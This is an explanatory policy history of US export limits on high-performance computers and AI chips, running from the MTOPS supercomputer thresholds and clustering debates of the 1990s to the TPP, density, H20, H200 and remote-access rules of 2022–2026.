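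In October 1997 most members of a group of government and industry experts still thought that clusters were no substitute for a supercomputer from a single manufacturer. They argued that a hostile state would need several years to write the software, and that by then the best computers would be about ten times faster. This argument holds only if the state wants to keep up with the United States. A state that needs a fixed amount of computing power to finish a particular weapon will still finish it, a few years late, however fast American computers have become.

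The more lasting objection is that some problems cannot be split among many computers. Advisers to the Commerce Department and a Pentagon official told GAO that clusters might be impractical for these problems and for battlefield operations that need answers quickly. If any of these uses were militarily important, limits on single machines could still be effective.

Limits on traditional supercomputers, such as those from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, would have covered a small market. Computer industry experts estimated that manufacturers sold about 300 of these machines a year. The Pentagon was replacing its own with parallel machines, and traditional ones made up fewer than 10 of the 40 supercomputers in one of its main inventories. Most American military work could evidently be divided among many processors, though a purpose-built parallel machine did it better than a cluster.

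### The official findings

In December 2000 GAO called the export control system for computers ineffective because it could not stop countries of concern from linking uncontrolled computers. A Livermore analysis had warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". President Clinton's two reports to Congress that year, which justified raising the limits, described clusters as cheap and widely available but did not mention that clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS. Officials did not consider clustering when they set the limits, and GAO said that doing so would have shown that the controls did not work.

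GAO also criticized the reports for saying little about what the government was giving up. The 1998 study by Goodman and his co-authors listed 172 military applications that Americans ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on computers of between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's August report discussed 22. The list somewhat overstates the loss, since the study cautioned that a program run on a fast machine might also run on a slower one.

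The Commerce and Defense departments generally agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS, but rejected its proposal for a panel of experts to look for something better. They said they were already studying the question, but provided no documents when GAO asked for them.

In February 2001 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion. The Pentagon had supported the limits until then, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). The board wrote that controls meant for supercomputers were now restricting low-end and mid-range servers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published its own study that spring. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that all three bodies wanted the government to drop MTOPS but disagreed about what should come next. The Defense Science Board considered controls on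 software more reliable, while CSIS thought no performance measure would be adequate and wanted to abolish the controls on these computers.

### Why a better measure would not have solved clustering

The weaknesses of MTOPS suggest that officials needed a better measure of performance. Commerce's technical committee studied three replacements:

- **Counting processors.** A licence might be necessary for any machine with eight or more. This limit would not go out of date as chips improved, but the committee found no agreement on what counts as one processor.
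- **Power consumption.** This measure compared the watts per MTOPS with the size of the computer's case. Two equally fast machines could get different scores because one came in a bigger box, and the committee rejected it.
- **A benchmark.** The obvious candidate was Linpack, a standard test program. Unlike MTOPS it records what a computer actually does, but the result changes with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could find ways around any chosen test.

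GAO pointed out that none of the three addressed clustering. Each would rate a computer when the manufacturer sells it, but a cluster does not exist until the buyer connects the machines. Under a limit of eight processors, for example, a buyer could import a hundred four-processor computers and connect them. Even a perfect measure of a single computer's speed would have had this flaw.

GAO collected nine other ideas from government and industry experts. Some would have tied the limit to sales figures or to the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. This would have kept the limit up to date, but it would still have applied only to single machines. Another idea was to rate each computer as if all its processor slots were full, so that a buyer could not get under the limit by importing a half-empty machine and filling it later. But the buyer could still have linked several full machines.

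Controlling network equipment was a more direct approach, since a cluster depends on it. But switches and network cards were cheap, and companies around the world made them, so the control would have worked only if every country that produced them had joined in. Industry representatives thought the government could control only some of the most expensive equipment, which was proprietary and needed the manufacturer's support.

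Software was no easier to control, because anyone could download the Linux operating system and much of the clustering software for free. The most important military programs were already secret or under export control, so it was unclear what a new restriction would add. Remote monitoring of exported computers would have required the buyer's cooperation, and officials told GAO that such monitoring could not show what a computer was being used for.

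Other proposals took clusters as given. The government could raise the limit to the 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS that a cluster could reach, which would at least have been consistent. It could restrict only the few machines that clusters could not replace, those with very fast connections between processor and memory. Or the Pentagon could assume that its adversaries had the computing power and prepare countermeasures.

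None of the twelve ideas was to limit the total computing power that one buyer could collect, which is what a cluster depends on. To enforce such a limit, officials would have had to track ordinary personal computers. Buyers in China acquired about 4.5 million PCs, small servers and workstations in 1998, and Chinese companies assembled more than half of them.

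## What kept the supercomputer limits in force

In January 2001 the Clinton administration announced that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", as quoted in IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. GAO had called the controls ineffective three weeks earlier. But the limit stayed in force, with Presidents Clinton and Bush each raising it once more, and in 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and set a new limit. A 1997 law made the limit hard to abolish. Limits on single machines also still caused trouble for some buyers, though it is hard to tell how much.

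### The 1998 defence act

When the Clinton administration relaxed the controls in 1996, it left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. Approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's evidence to the U.S. Senate. Congress then learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American machines. It responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

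Under the act, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country such as China, Russia or India. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials had to check on each of these computers after delivery. To raise the level, the President had to send Congress a report on whether such computers were available from other countries, all their potential uses of military significance, and what those uses would mean for American security.

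A higher level for notices could take effect only six months after the report, until Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe this as a cut from 120 days, but 120 days was the wait for moving a country out of tier 3. That wait still applied in 2006, when the President reported on Bulgaria's move on 3 February and it took effect on 3 June.

The wait had a limited effect. In February 2000 the limit for civilian buyers rose to 20,000 MTOPS immediately, while the level for notices stayed at 6,500 until August. Until then, any of the four departments could still stop a sale between those levels, but they rarely objected to any. The act's notice level of 2,000 MTOPS lasted until January 2000, by which time the fastest personal computers had passed it, so exporters had to give notice of some desktop machines.

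The act did much more to keep a limit in place. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, President Clinton wanted to end the controls in January 2001, but he kept them because the act required them, and he advised the next administration to seek repeal. That December the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, remove its limit on computers. Most members were in favour, but the Commerce Department told GAO that the United States could not agree, partly because the act obliged it to use MTOPS. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207.

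But the act did not keep the limit low, because the President only had to send a report and wait to raise it. GAO criticized the report behind every increase from 1999 to 2002, but all of the increases went ahead. The Defense agency that wrote the sections on military uses in 2000 told GAO that it lacked the resources for its own review. The agency took its information from the 1998 study by Goodman and others, and covered three of the study's ten categories of use.

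### Servers that arrived late

New hardware sometimes reached the market more slowly than officials had predicted, which kept existing limits useful for longer. The clearest case is the increase of the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report of December 2001 predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. GAO asked all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, and some said there was neither the software nor the market for such powerful machines.

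The prediction had come from the industry. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies, asked in a letter for a higher limit. One of its two chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs. Industry representatives told Defense officials that the servers would flood the market. Commerce looked at the manufacturers' websites but made no formal assessment of what foreign companies were selling. Its officials told GAO that this was because the industry had made its case informally and the department lacked the resources.

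Commerce replied that it had also consulted its technical advisers, other governments and the intelligence agencies. It argued that Itanium chips and clustering equipment would put this much computing power within reach even if the market for the servers developed slowly. That is a good reason to doubt any limit on single machines, but it does not explain why officials chose 190,000.

By the 1995 study's two-year rule, the 32-processor server would have become uncontrollable in about 2004, so without the mistake the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS could have covered it for two more years. However, the limit was stopping very few sales. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above it and approved 15, including six for China. GAO took the small number of sales as a reason to keep the old limit, since it was costing American manufacturers little.

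### The inconvenience of clusters

Los Alamos staff told GAO in 2000 that clusters were easier to build than to run, but officials still disagreed in 2002 about how much this mattered. Two senior Pentagon offices believed that countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS from commercial parts, and that this made all the controls on high-performance computers ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that these countries still faced significant obstacles. A Defense Department study of October 2001 supported the two agencies' view. It found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American manufacturers, and concluded that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of computer.

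The State Department disagreed. It admitted clusters had drawbacks, but argued that they would take only slightly longer and that weapons design does not need instant answers. Los Alamos and Livermore, the American weapons laboratories, were themselves moving to clusters. The department also suspected that some of the countries under the controls were among the best at writing the software that clusters needed.

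GAO accepted that clusters were possible but replied that they were slower and took more labour. By raising the limit to 190,000, the government had spared buyers those drawbacks, because they could now import the large machine.

State's argument seems stronger for weapons design. The Energy Department concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapon designers. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would exceed that even if it ran at a third of its rating. GAO's point is stronger for the few calculations that do not divide well among separate computers, and the next version of the controls focused on machines built for such work.

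### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Commerce Department convened a panel of experts in 2004, as GAO had recommended, and the panel agreed to replace MTOPS. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), took effect on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, explained in the Federal Register that MTOPS did not distinguish enough between cheap machines and special-order ones. MTOPS also counted low-precision operations that mass-market chips perform for multimedia, which could double a chip's apparent value for scientific work.

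APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that scientific programs usually need. The calculation starts with each processor's peak rate, R, which is the number of these operations it can complete in a cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. It multiplies each rate by a weight, W, and adds up the results for all n processors in the machine:

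APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. Vector machines, such as Cray's, get the higher weight because they reached a larger share of their peak speed in practice. The bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines compared. To get the higher weight, a processor needed at least eight registers (small stores inside the chip) that each held 64 or more numbers, which excluded ordinary chips that could process only a few numbers at a time.

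The first limit was 0.75 WT. A processor that completes four operations per cycle at three billion cycles a second performs 0.012 trillion operations per second. An ordinary processor of that speed counts as 0.0036 WT, so a machine with 208 of them stays below the limit. A vector processor of the same speed counts as 0.0108 WT, so the limit allows only 69. In unweighted terms, an ordinary machine could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second without a licence, and a vector machine about 0.83 trillion.

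The rules for adding up processors separated the two kinds of machine even more sharply. They combined processors that shared memory or were connected by specially designed hardware, but not computers connected by a local network, so a home-made cluster had no APP, whatever its size. Officials had considered clusters this time, and chose the limit partly because Chinese clusters of commercial parts had appeared on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. They gave up on controlling clusters and kept a licence requirement for the special-order machines that clusters could not fully replace. The rules also covered some equipment for linking computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but exempted network controllers.

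The new limit affected very little trade. The bureau expected licence applications to fall by about 90 percent over six months, a drop of six applications. It expected this reduction to shrink as manufacturers sold faster machines. APP was a better measure of a single machine, but a fixed number of weighted teraflops goes out of date for the same reason a fixed number of MTOPS did.

The Wassenaar members had agreed to the limit of 0.75, but GAO could not work out how officials had chosen it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that the agencies had collected a lot of data but had not recorded how they got from it to 0.75. Part of the evidence was the Top500 list, whose entries come from the owners and makers of the computers. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and buyers in countries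 such as China and Russia could now import 28 of them without a licence or conditions.

The change also casts some doubt on the argument that the law forced officials to keep using MTOPS. The House had refused to repeal the 1998 provisions, but in 2006 the President introduced the new measure by sending Congress a report under the same act.

### Arzamas-16

During the Cold War, American firms made almost all of the world's few supercomputers. Japan, the other main producer, coordinated its sales with the United States from 1984. CoCom, the Western committee that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, could also stop a member country from exporting a machine, which its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot do. McLoughlin and Fergusson think the collapse of the Eastern bloc proved that CoCom had an effect, because it confirmed how far behind Soviet technology was. The controls probably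 caused some of that lag, but so did the Soviet economy.

The controls worked less well in the 1990s. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy first tried to buy American computers legally. It applied for an IBM machine of only 780 MTOPS for Arzamas-16, the closed laboratory that designed the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. After the United States refused, the ministry found other sellers. Diamond (1997) reported in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* that the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, told a press conference in January 1997 that Russia had acquired five American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. Four were Silicon Graphics servers with a combined performance above 4,400 MTOPS, and the fifth was an IBM system of 10,000 MTOPS.

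The IBM sales went through Russian companies that acted as agents for the laboratory. They brought in $2.1 million, and prosecutors said that IBM's subsidiary knew what the laboratory did when negotiations began in 1995 (Washington Post (1998)). In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of illegal export. It paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million, the maximum, and a civil penalty of $171,000, together about four times its revenue from the sales. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) reports that the bureau also denied the company export privileges for two years but suspended the ban.

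Other sellers had supplied Russian weapons laboratories. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 to illegal exports made in 1996 and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine. A Texas company, Jet Info Systems, agreed to pay $40,000 to settle allegations that it had twice sent computers from Germany through the Netherlands to Arzamas-16 in 1996.

The United States first demanded that Russia return the IBM computers. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move 16 of them to a new civilian computing centre in Sarov, the same closed city. In a similar dispute with China, the United States did get the computer back. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems had sold it without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha in 1997, and it was back in the United States by that November.

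These cases count both for and against the limits. A weapons laboratory got machines that the rules were meant to deny it, and the minister felt safe enough to boast about them. But without a licence requirement there would have been no crime to prosecute and no grounds to demand the computers back. The fines also gave other exporters a reason to be careful about their customers, although nobody has measured how many sales this prevented.

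### Checks after delivery

The 1998 act relied on visits to check exported computers, but by September 1999 Commerce had completed only 104 checks, about 27 percent of those due on computers exported in fiscal year 1998. Two-thirds of the unchecked computers were in China.

China allowed no checks until June 1998. The arrangement it then accepted, which GAO described to the Senate in May 2000, gave it control of the process. American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and American officials could attend only by invitation. China could choose the date or refuse, and it allowed no checks more than six months after a computer had arrived. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, though some were for computers that had become too slow to need controls.

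An inspector could confirm that the computer was where the exporter had said it would be, but Energy officials told GAO that an owner could easily hide what it was doing. To find out, experts would have had to examine the machine's internal data, which was possible but expensive and intrusive. Still, six of the 400 export checks that Commerce's enforcement staff reviewed in fiscal year 1998 led to further action.

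### Uses that nobody named

GAO's most basic complaint, which it made to the Senate, was that the government had not identified the security interests it was protecting at each level of performance, or how countries of concern would benefit from faster computers. The President's report of July 1999 acknowledged that the machines it was freeing from controls had important military uses, such as advanced aircraft design and sensors for hunting submarines. It said that these uses would have needed controls if the machines had not been so widely available.

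Officials tracked the 1995 test's uncontrollable level and ignored its required level. Defense officials said they had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what the government thought it could control. Without a list of uses to protect, nobody could tell when the limit had stopped protecting anything important. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs, so by 2002 the limit can't have been protecting much.

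The Defense Department told GAO in 2006 that a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too fast. It also said that computers last three to six years, and that many of those already exported were therefore becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer too old to be useful to the United States could still have military value for a country of concern.

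## How the limits on AI chips have fared since 2022

The American limit on computer exports remained in place after its formula changed in 2006, and officials kept raising it. By late 2022 it had risen from 0.75 to 29 weighted teraflops, according to a comment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) summarized in the Federal Register, and it was due to rise to 70. In October 2022 the bureau added a separate limit for AI chips going to China. The Biden administration wanted to keep this limit from rising as American chips improved, and for the first two years officials only tightened it.

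### The rule of October 2022

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached both of two thresholds. One was a score of 4,800 on a measure of speed that the bureau now calls total processing performance (TPP). The other was for the speed of the chip's connections to other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, adding both directions together and excluding traffic to the chip's memory. Officials would refuse nearly all licences for China.

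The formula for TPP is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Chips work with numbers of different lengths, so the exporter calculates TPP for each length and takes the highest result. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit integers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by the length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it does more operations on shorter numbers, which was one of the faults of MTOPS. But TPP still measures peak speed and does not account for the time a chip spends waiting for data.

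The limit on connections was meant to address clustering, which the 1990s controls had ignored. Chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly, so slow connections leave them idle. But the bureau restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so a chip of any speed was exempt if its connections were slow enough.

Nvidia soon began legally selling Chinese customers two chips of this kind. The A800 was an A100 with connections of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100. Within a year, the bureau decided that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warning companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government's new rule took effect in November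 2023, 13 months after the limits of October 2022.

### Performance density

The bureau's second rule replaced the test for connections with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. If a designer cut an A100 into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and the three together would match the original's performance. But each piece would also have a third of the area, so its density would be the same as the A100's, about 6.0, and it would still need a licence.

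Lowering the TPP line to 1,600 alone would have caught many old data-centre chips and gaming chips, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained at the time. Density separates new designs from old ones, because better manufacturing fits more operations into the same area. A middle band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the bureau 25 days before shipping these to China.

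Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the rule below a TPP of 4,800, and above it they need only the notification. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, already exceeded that threshold in 2023. In the 1990s, a limit on whole computers had become absurd once desktop processors passed it, and the bureau wrote that it wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer chips as they improved. With this exemption, the rule's effectiveness depends on gaming chips remaining a poor way to train large models.

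The table applies the formulas to the chips most important to this history. The density figures use Nvidia's processor areas, which are 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the rest.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |
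| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence, normally refused |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | Free | Licence, normally refused |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | Not yet on sale | Licence, case by case since January 2026 |

### The H20 and the neglect of memory

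Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits of the second rule, as it had designed the A800 to stay within those of the first. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is just below 3.2, so it falls outside both parts of the middle band.

This redesign gave up more performance than the last one. The H20's processor is as large as the H100's but has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so a Chinese buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on paper. Unlike the old limit on connections between chips, density limits make legal chips wasteful to produce.

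But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, and the rule did not count memory speed. CSIS calls this problem a "memory wall" because processors have become so fast that they often wait for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor. CSIS puts its speed at 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with 25 gigabytes per second for ordinary memory. Memory speed matters most for inference, where the chip has to reread the model's weights for each piece of text it generates.

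In December 2024 the US government banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation onwards. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or connections. But in August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it.

### The H200

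President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with the H100's processor and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. Under it, officials would now consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are both below these limits.

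The increase from 4,800 to 21,000 over three and a quarter years works out to about 57 percent a year. That is similar to the pace between 1996 and 2002, when the limit for civilian buyers in China rose by about 70 percent a year. But a computer under those earlier limits needed no licence, while a chip under the 21,000 line still needs one, with a long list of conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment, the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

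That last condition is new, since the supercomputer rules never limited how many machines a country could buy. The cap is generous for a popular chip because it rises with American sales, but it rightly limits the total quantity sold.

The justification also changed. Officials raised the old limits saying they could no longer control the machines, which is the lower bound in the 1995 test. For the H200, the bureau cited the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and nobody argued that the chip was uncontrollable. President Trump also wanted a quarter of the proceeds, which the government collected as a tariff by routing the chips through the United States.

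Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200 chips to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Kessler was pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

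Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the third quarter and stopped selling them in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of roughly $27,000 a chip, that comes to about 90,000 chips. If one developer ran them all in one place at 40 percent of top speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A single quarter of licensed sales was therefore enough for a training run at the California threshold, though the chips went to several buyers.

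### Chips in other countries

Chinese companies can rent time on chips in other countries instead of importing them. The 2023 rule partly addressed this by extending the controls to 43 more countries and requiring licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. CSET noted at the time that these companies could still rent from cloud providers based outside China, including American ones, and expected the government to deal with that gap in the coming year.

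In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The department's own rule came into force on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres that work as a unit count as one. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

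Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40 percent of top speed, they would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. So the limit is very low for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. Like the bureau's 2022 control on chips for supercomputers in China, the rule adds up the chips that work together. None of the ideas GAO collected in 2000 would have done this.

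The same rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion rule. The category for model weights has gone too, so there is no longer an equivalent rule for models trained on the chips.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) gives some idea of how much the gap mattered. It quotes a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Licensed sales at the third-quarter rate would have been under $10 billion a year. The forecast covers all the new restrictions, and some of the lost sales would have gone to customers with no connection to China. Even so, rented chips were probably a larger source of computing power for Chinese companies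 than licensed imports. Technopolis News also writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in foreign data centres, but doesn't say what they are.

Smuggling has been smaller than this, but still substantial. CSIS mentions single orders above $100 million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is this wide because smuggling is hard to measure. By comparison, the scandal in the 1990s was over 17 computers at a Russian weapons laboratory.

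### What is different from the 1990s

The limits on AI chips have eroded in all the same ways as the supercomputer limits. Companies have built products that fall just under the threshold, customers have linked weaker machines together, and hardware has reached buyers through other countries. But three facts about AI chips slow the erosion.

The first is how few companies make the parts. American suppliers nearly monopolized computers in the 1990s as well, but electronics shops sold the processors inside them. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and in 2023 three companies made practically all of it: SK Hynix with 53 percent of the market, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9. The most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

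China has made some progress despite the limits. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, although the American rules were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. SMIC had used older lithography machines and built up each fine pattern in several exposures, as Taiwan's TSMC had once done. This method takes more steps per chip. CSIS also reports that Chinese manufacturers had not mastered HBM2E memory when the ban on it took effect, and that Huawei's best AI chips still depended on Samsung's memory.

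The scale of the largest training runs also helps controls work. Avalon, the Los Alamos cluster of 1998, cost $150,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days needs about 29,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $800 million at $27,000 each, not counting the building and electricity. A university can't buy that many, and it is hard for anyone to do so unnoticed. Even if thousands of chips get past a control, it can still hold back the largest training runs.

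The third is that data-centre chips have little use at home. In the 1990s, any of the millions of PCs in China could have been part of a cluster. The equivalent pool today would be gaming cards, which have less memory and much slower connections than data-centre chips.

Linking many weaker chips can still make up for their lower speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which came out in 2025, links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis put its peak speed at 300 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips and almost four times the power. China can probably build the power stations, but it is unclear whether it can make enough chips, because they are already in short supply and each such system needs so many.

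### Do the controls build up a rival?

In *H200*, James Lewis, a former official at the State and Commerce departments, argues that the United States has learned nothing from earlier export controls that hurt American companies more than their targets. When the United States blocked satellite exports, Europe developed its own components and China's Long March rockets went on to succeed without American business. Foreign software companies gained ground while the United States restricted encryption exports, which it stopped doing in 1999. When it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own and became a competitor.

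Lewis argues that buyers could get around the MTOPS limit on computers by combining chips below it, that officials had to keep changing the limit as chips improved, and that the controls encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, now the third largest in the world. Lewis expects the same from the AI controls and thinks the United States should capture the Chinese market instead.

The first two points have proved right since 2022. The A800, H800 and H20 show how quickly a company can design around a numerical limit, and officials have rewritten the rules almost every year. The third point is harder to judge because China was already spending heavily on chips. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the AI controls. The bureau admitted in 2023 that its rules might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity, and those suppliers have taken it. By August 2026,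 according to James's headline, domestic chips were cornering the Chinese market.

Lewis's examples are also a poor match for AI chips. Many countries can build drones or write encryption software. Lewis concedes that controls succeeded with military jet engines, where they protected the knowledge of how to make the parts. Advanced lithography and stacked memory look more like jet engines than drones.

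A more immediate problem with the proposal to capture the market is that the Chinese government was refusing most H200s while the United States was offering them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Lewis could answer that the controls led Beijing to this preference, and he may be partly right, but it would still be too late to reverse it by selling more chips.

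Defenders of the controls say the rules leave China with fewer chips and slow it down, not that they stop it. A commenter on the first rule told the bureau that China would probably manage to make the advanced chips it needed, but "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". The commenter meant this as a criticism, but it fairly describes what chip controls can realistically achieve.

Figures for Chinese output support the claim about quantity. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs with the speed the CloudMatrix figures imply, their combined top speed would be about 1.6×10^20 FLOP/s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that October that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors in about a year. Each chip contains two of these processors, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips, with a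 combined top speed of about 7.5×10^21 FLOP/s. Huawei's maximum would be about 2 percent of that.

Some private analysts thought Huawei was making several times more than Kessler said, partly from a stock of processors that TSMC had produced. Four times Kessler's figure would still be only 8 percent of Nvidia's shipments. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That would be 6 percent of what Nvidia shipped in that earlier year, and Nvidia's output has grown since. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so China's total is higher than Huawei's.

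The delay is shorter than one might infer from these percentages. The 910C has nearly 80 percent of the H100's peak speed and reached customers in quantity about two and a half years after the H100 did.

Whether China can reach a fixed threshold, though, depends on its total computing power, not on its share of world output. At 40 percent of top speed, Huawei's 200,000 chips could perform about 5×10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, enough for five training runs at the 10^26 threshold. At half that speed, to allow for worse software, they could still complete more than two. By the 1995 test, China's uncontrollable level was therefore already above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, counting only the chips it could make at home. No American rule can keep it from training a model of that size. The controls can still affect how many such models China trains, how far beyond 10^26 it can go, and how much computing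 power it has left for running them.

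## How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Chinese companies can already make enough chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but how much that model could do depends on the year they train it. Chip controls slow the growth of the uncontrollable level but have little effect on the required level, which falls as algorithms improve. Estimates of the fall range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. A training-run threshold keeps roughly its original meaning for a year or two at the low end of that range, but loses it within months at the high end.

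### Where the gains come from

Some of the gains come from a model's architecture, the way it arranges its calculations. Until about 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, relates each word directly to the words before it, and nearly all leading models now use some form of it. A later change, mixture of experts, uses only part of the model for each word. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this saves about half the compute.

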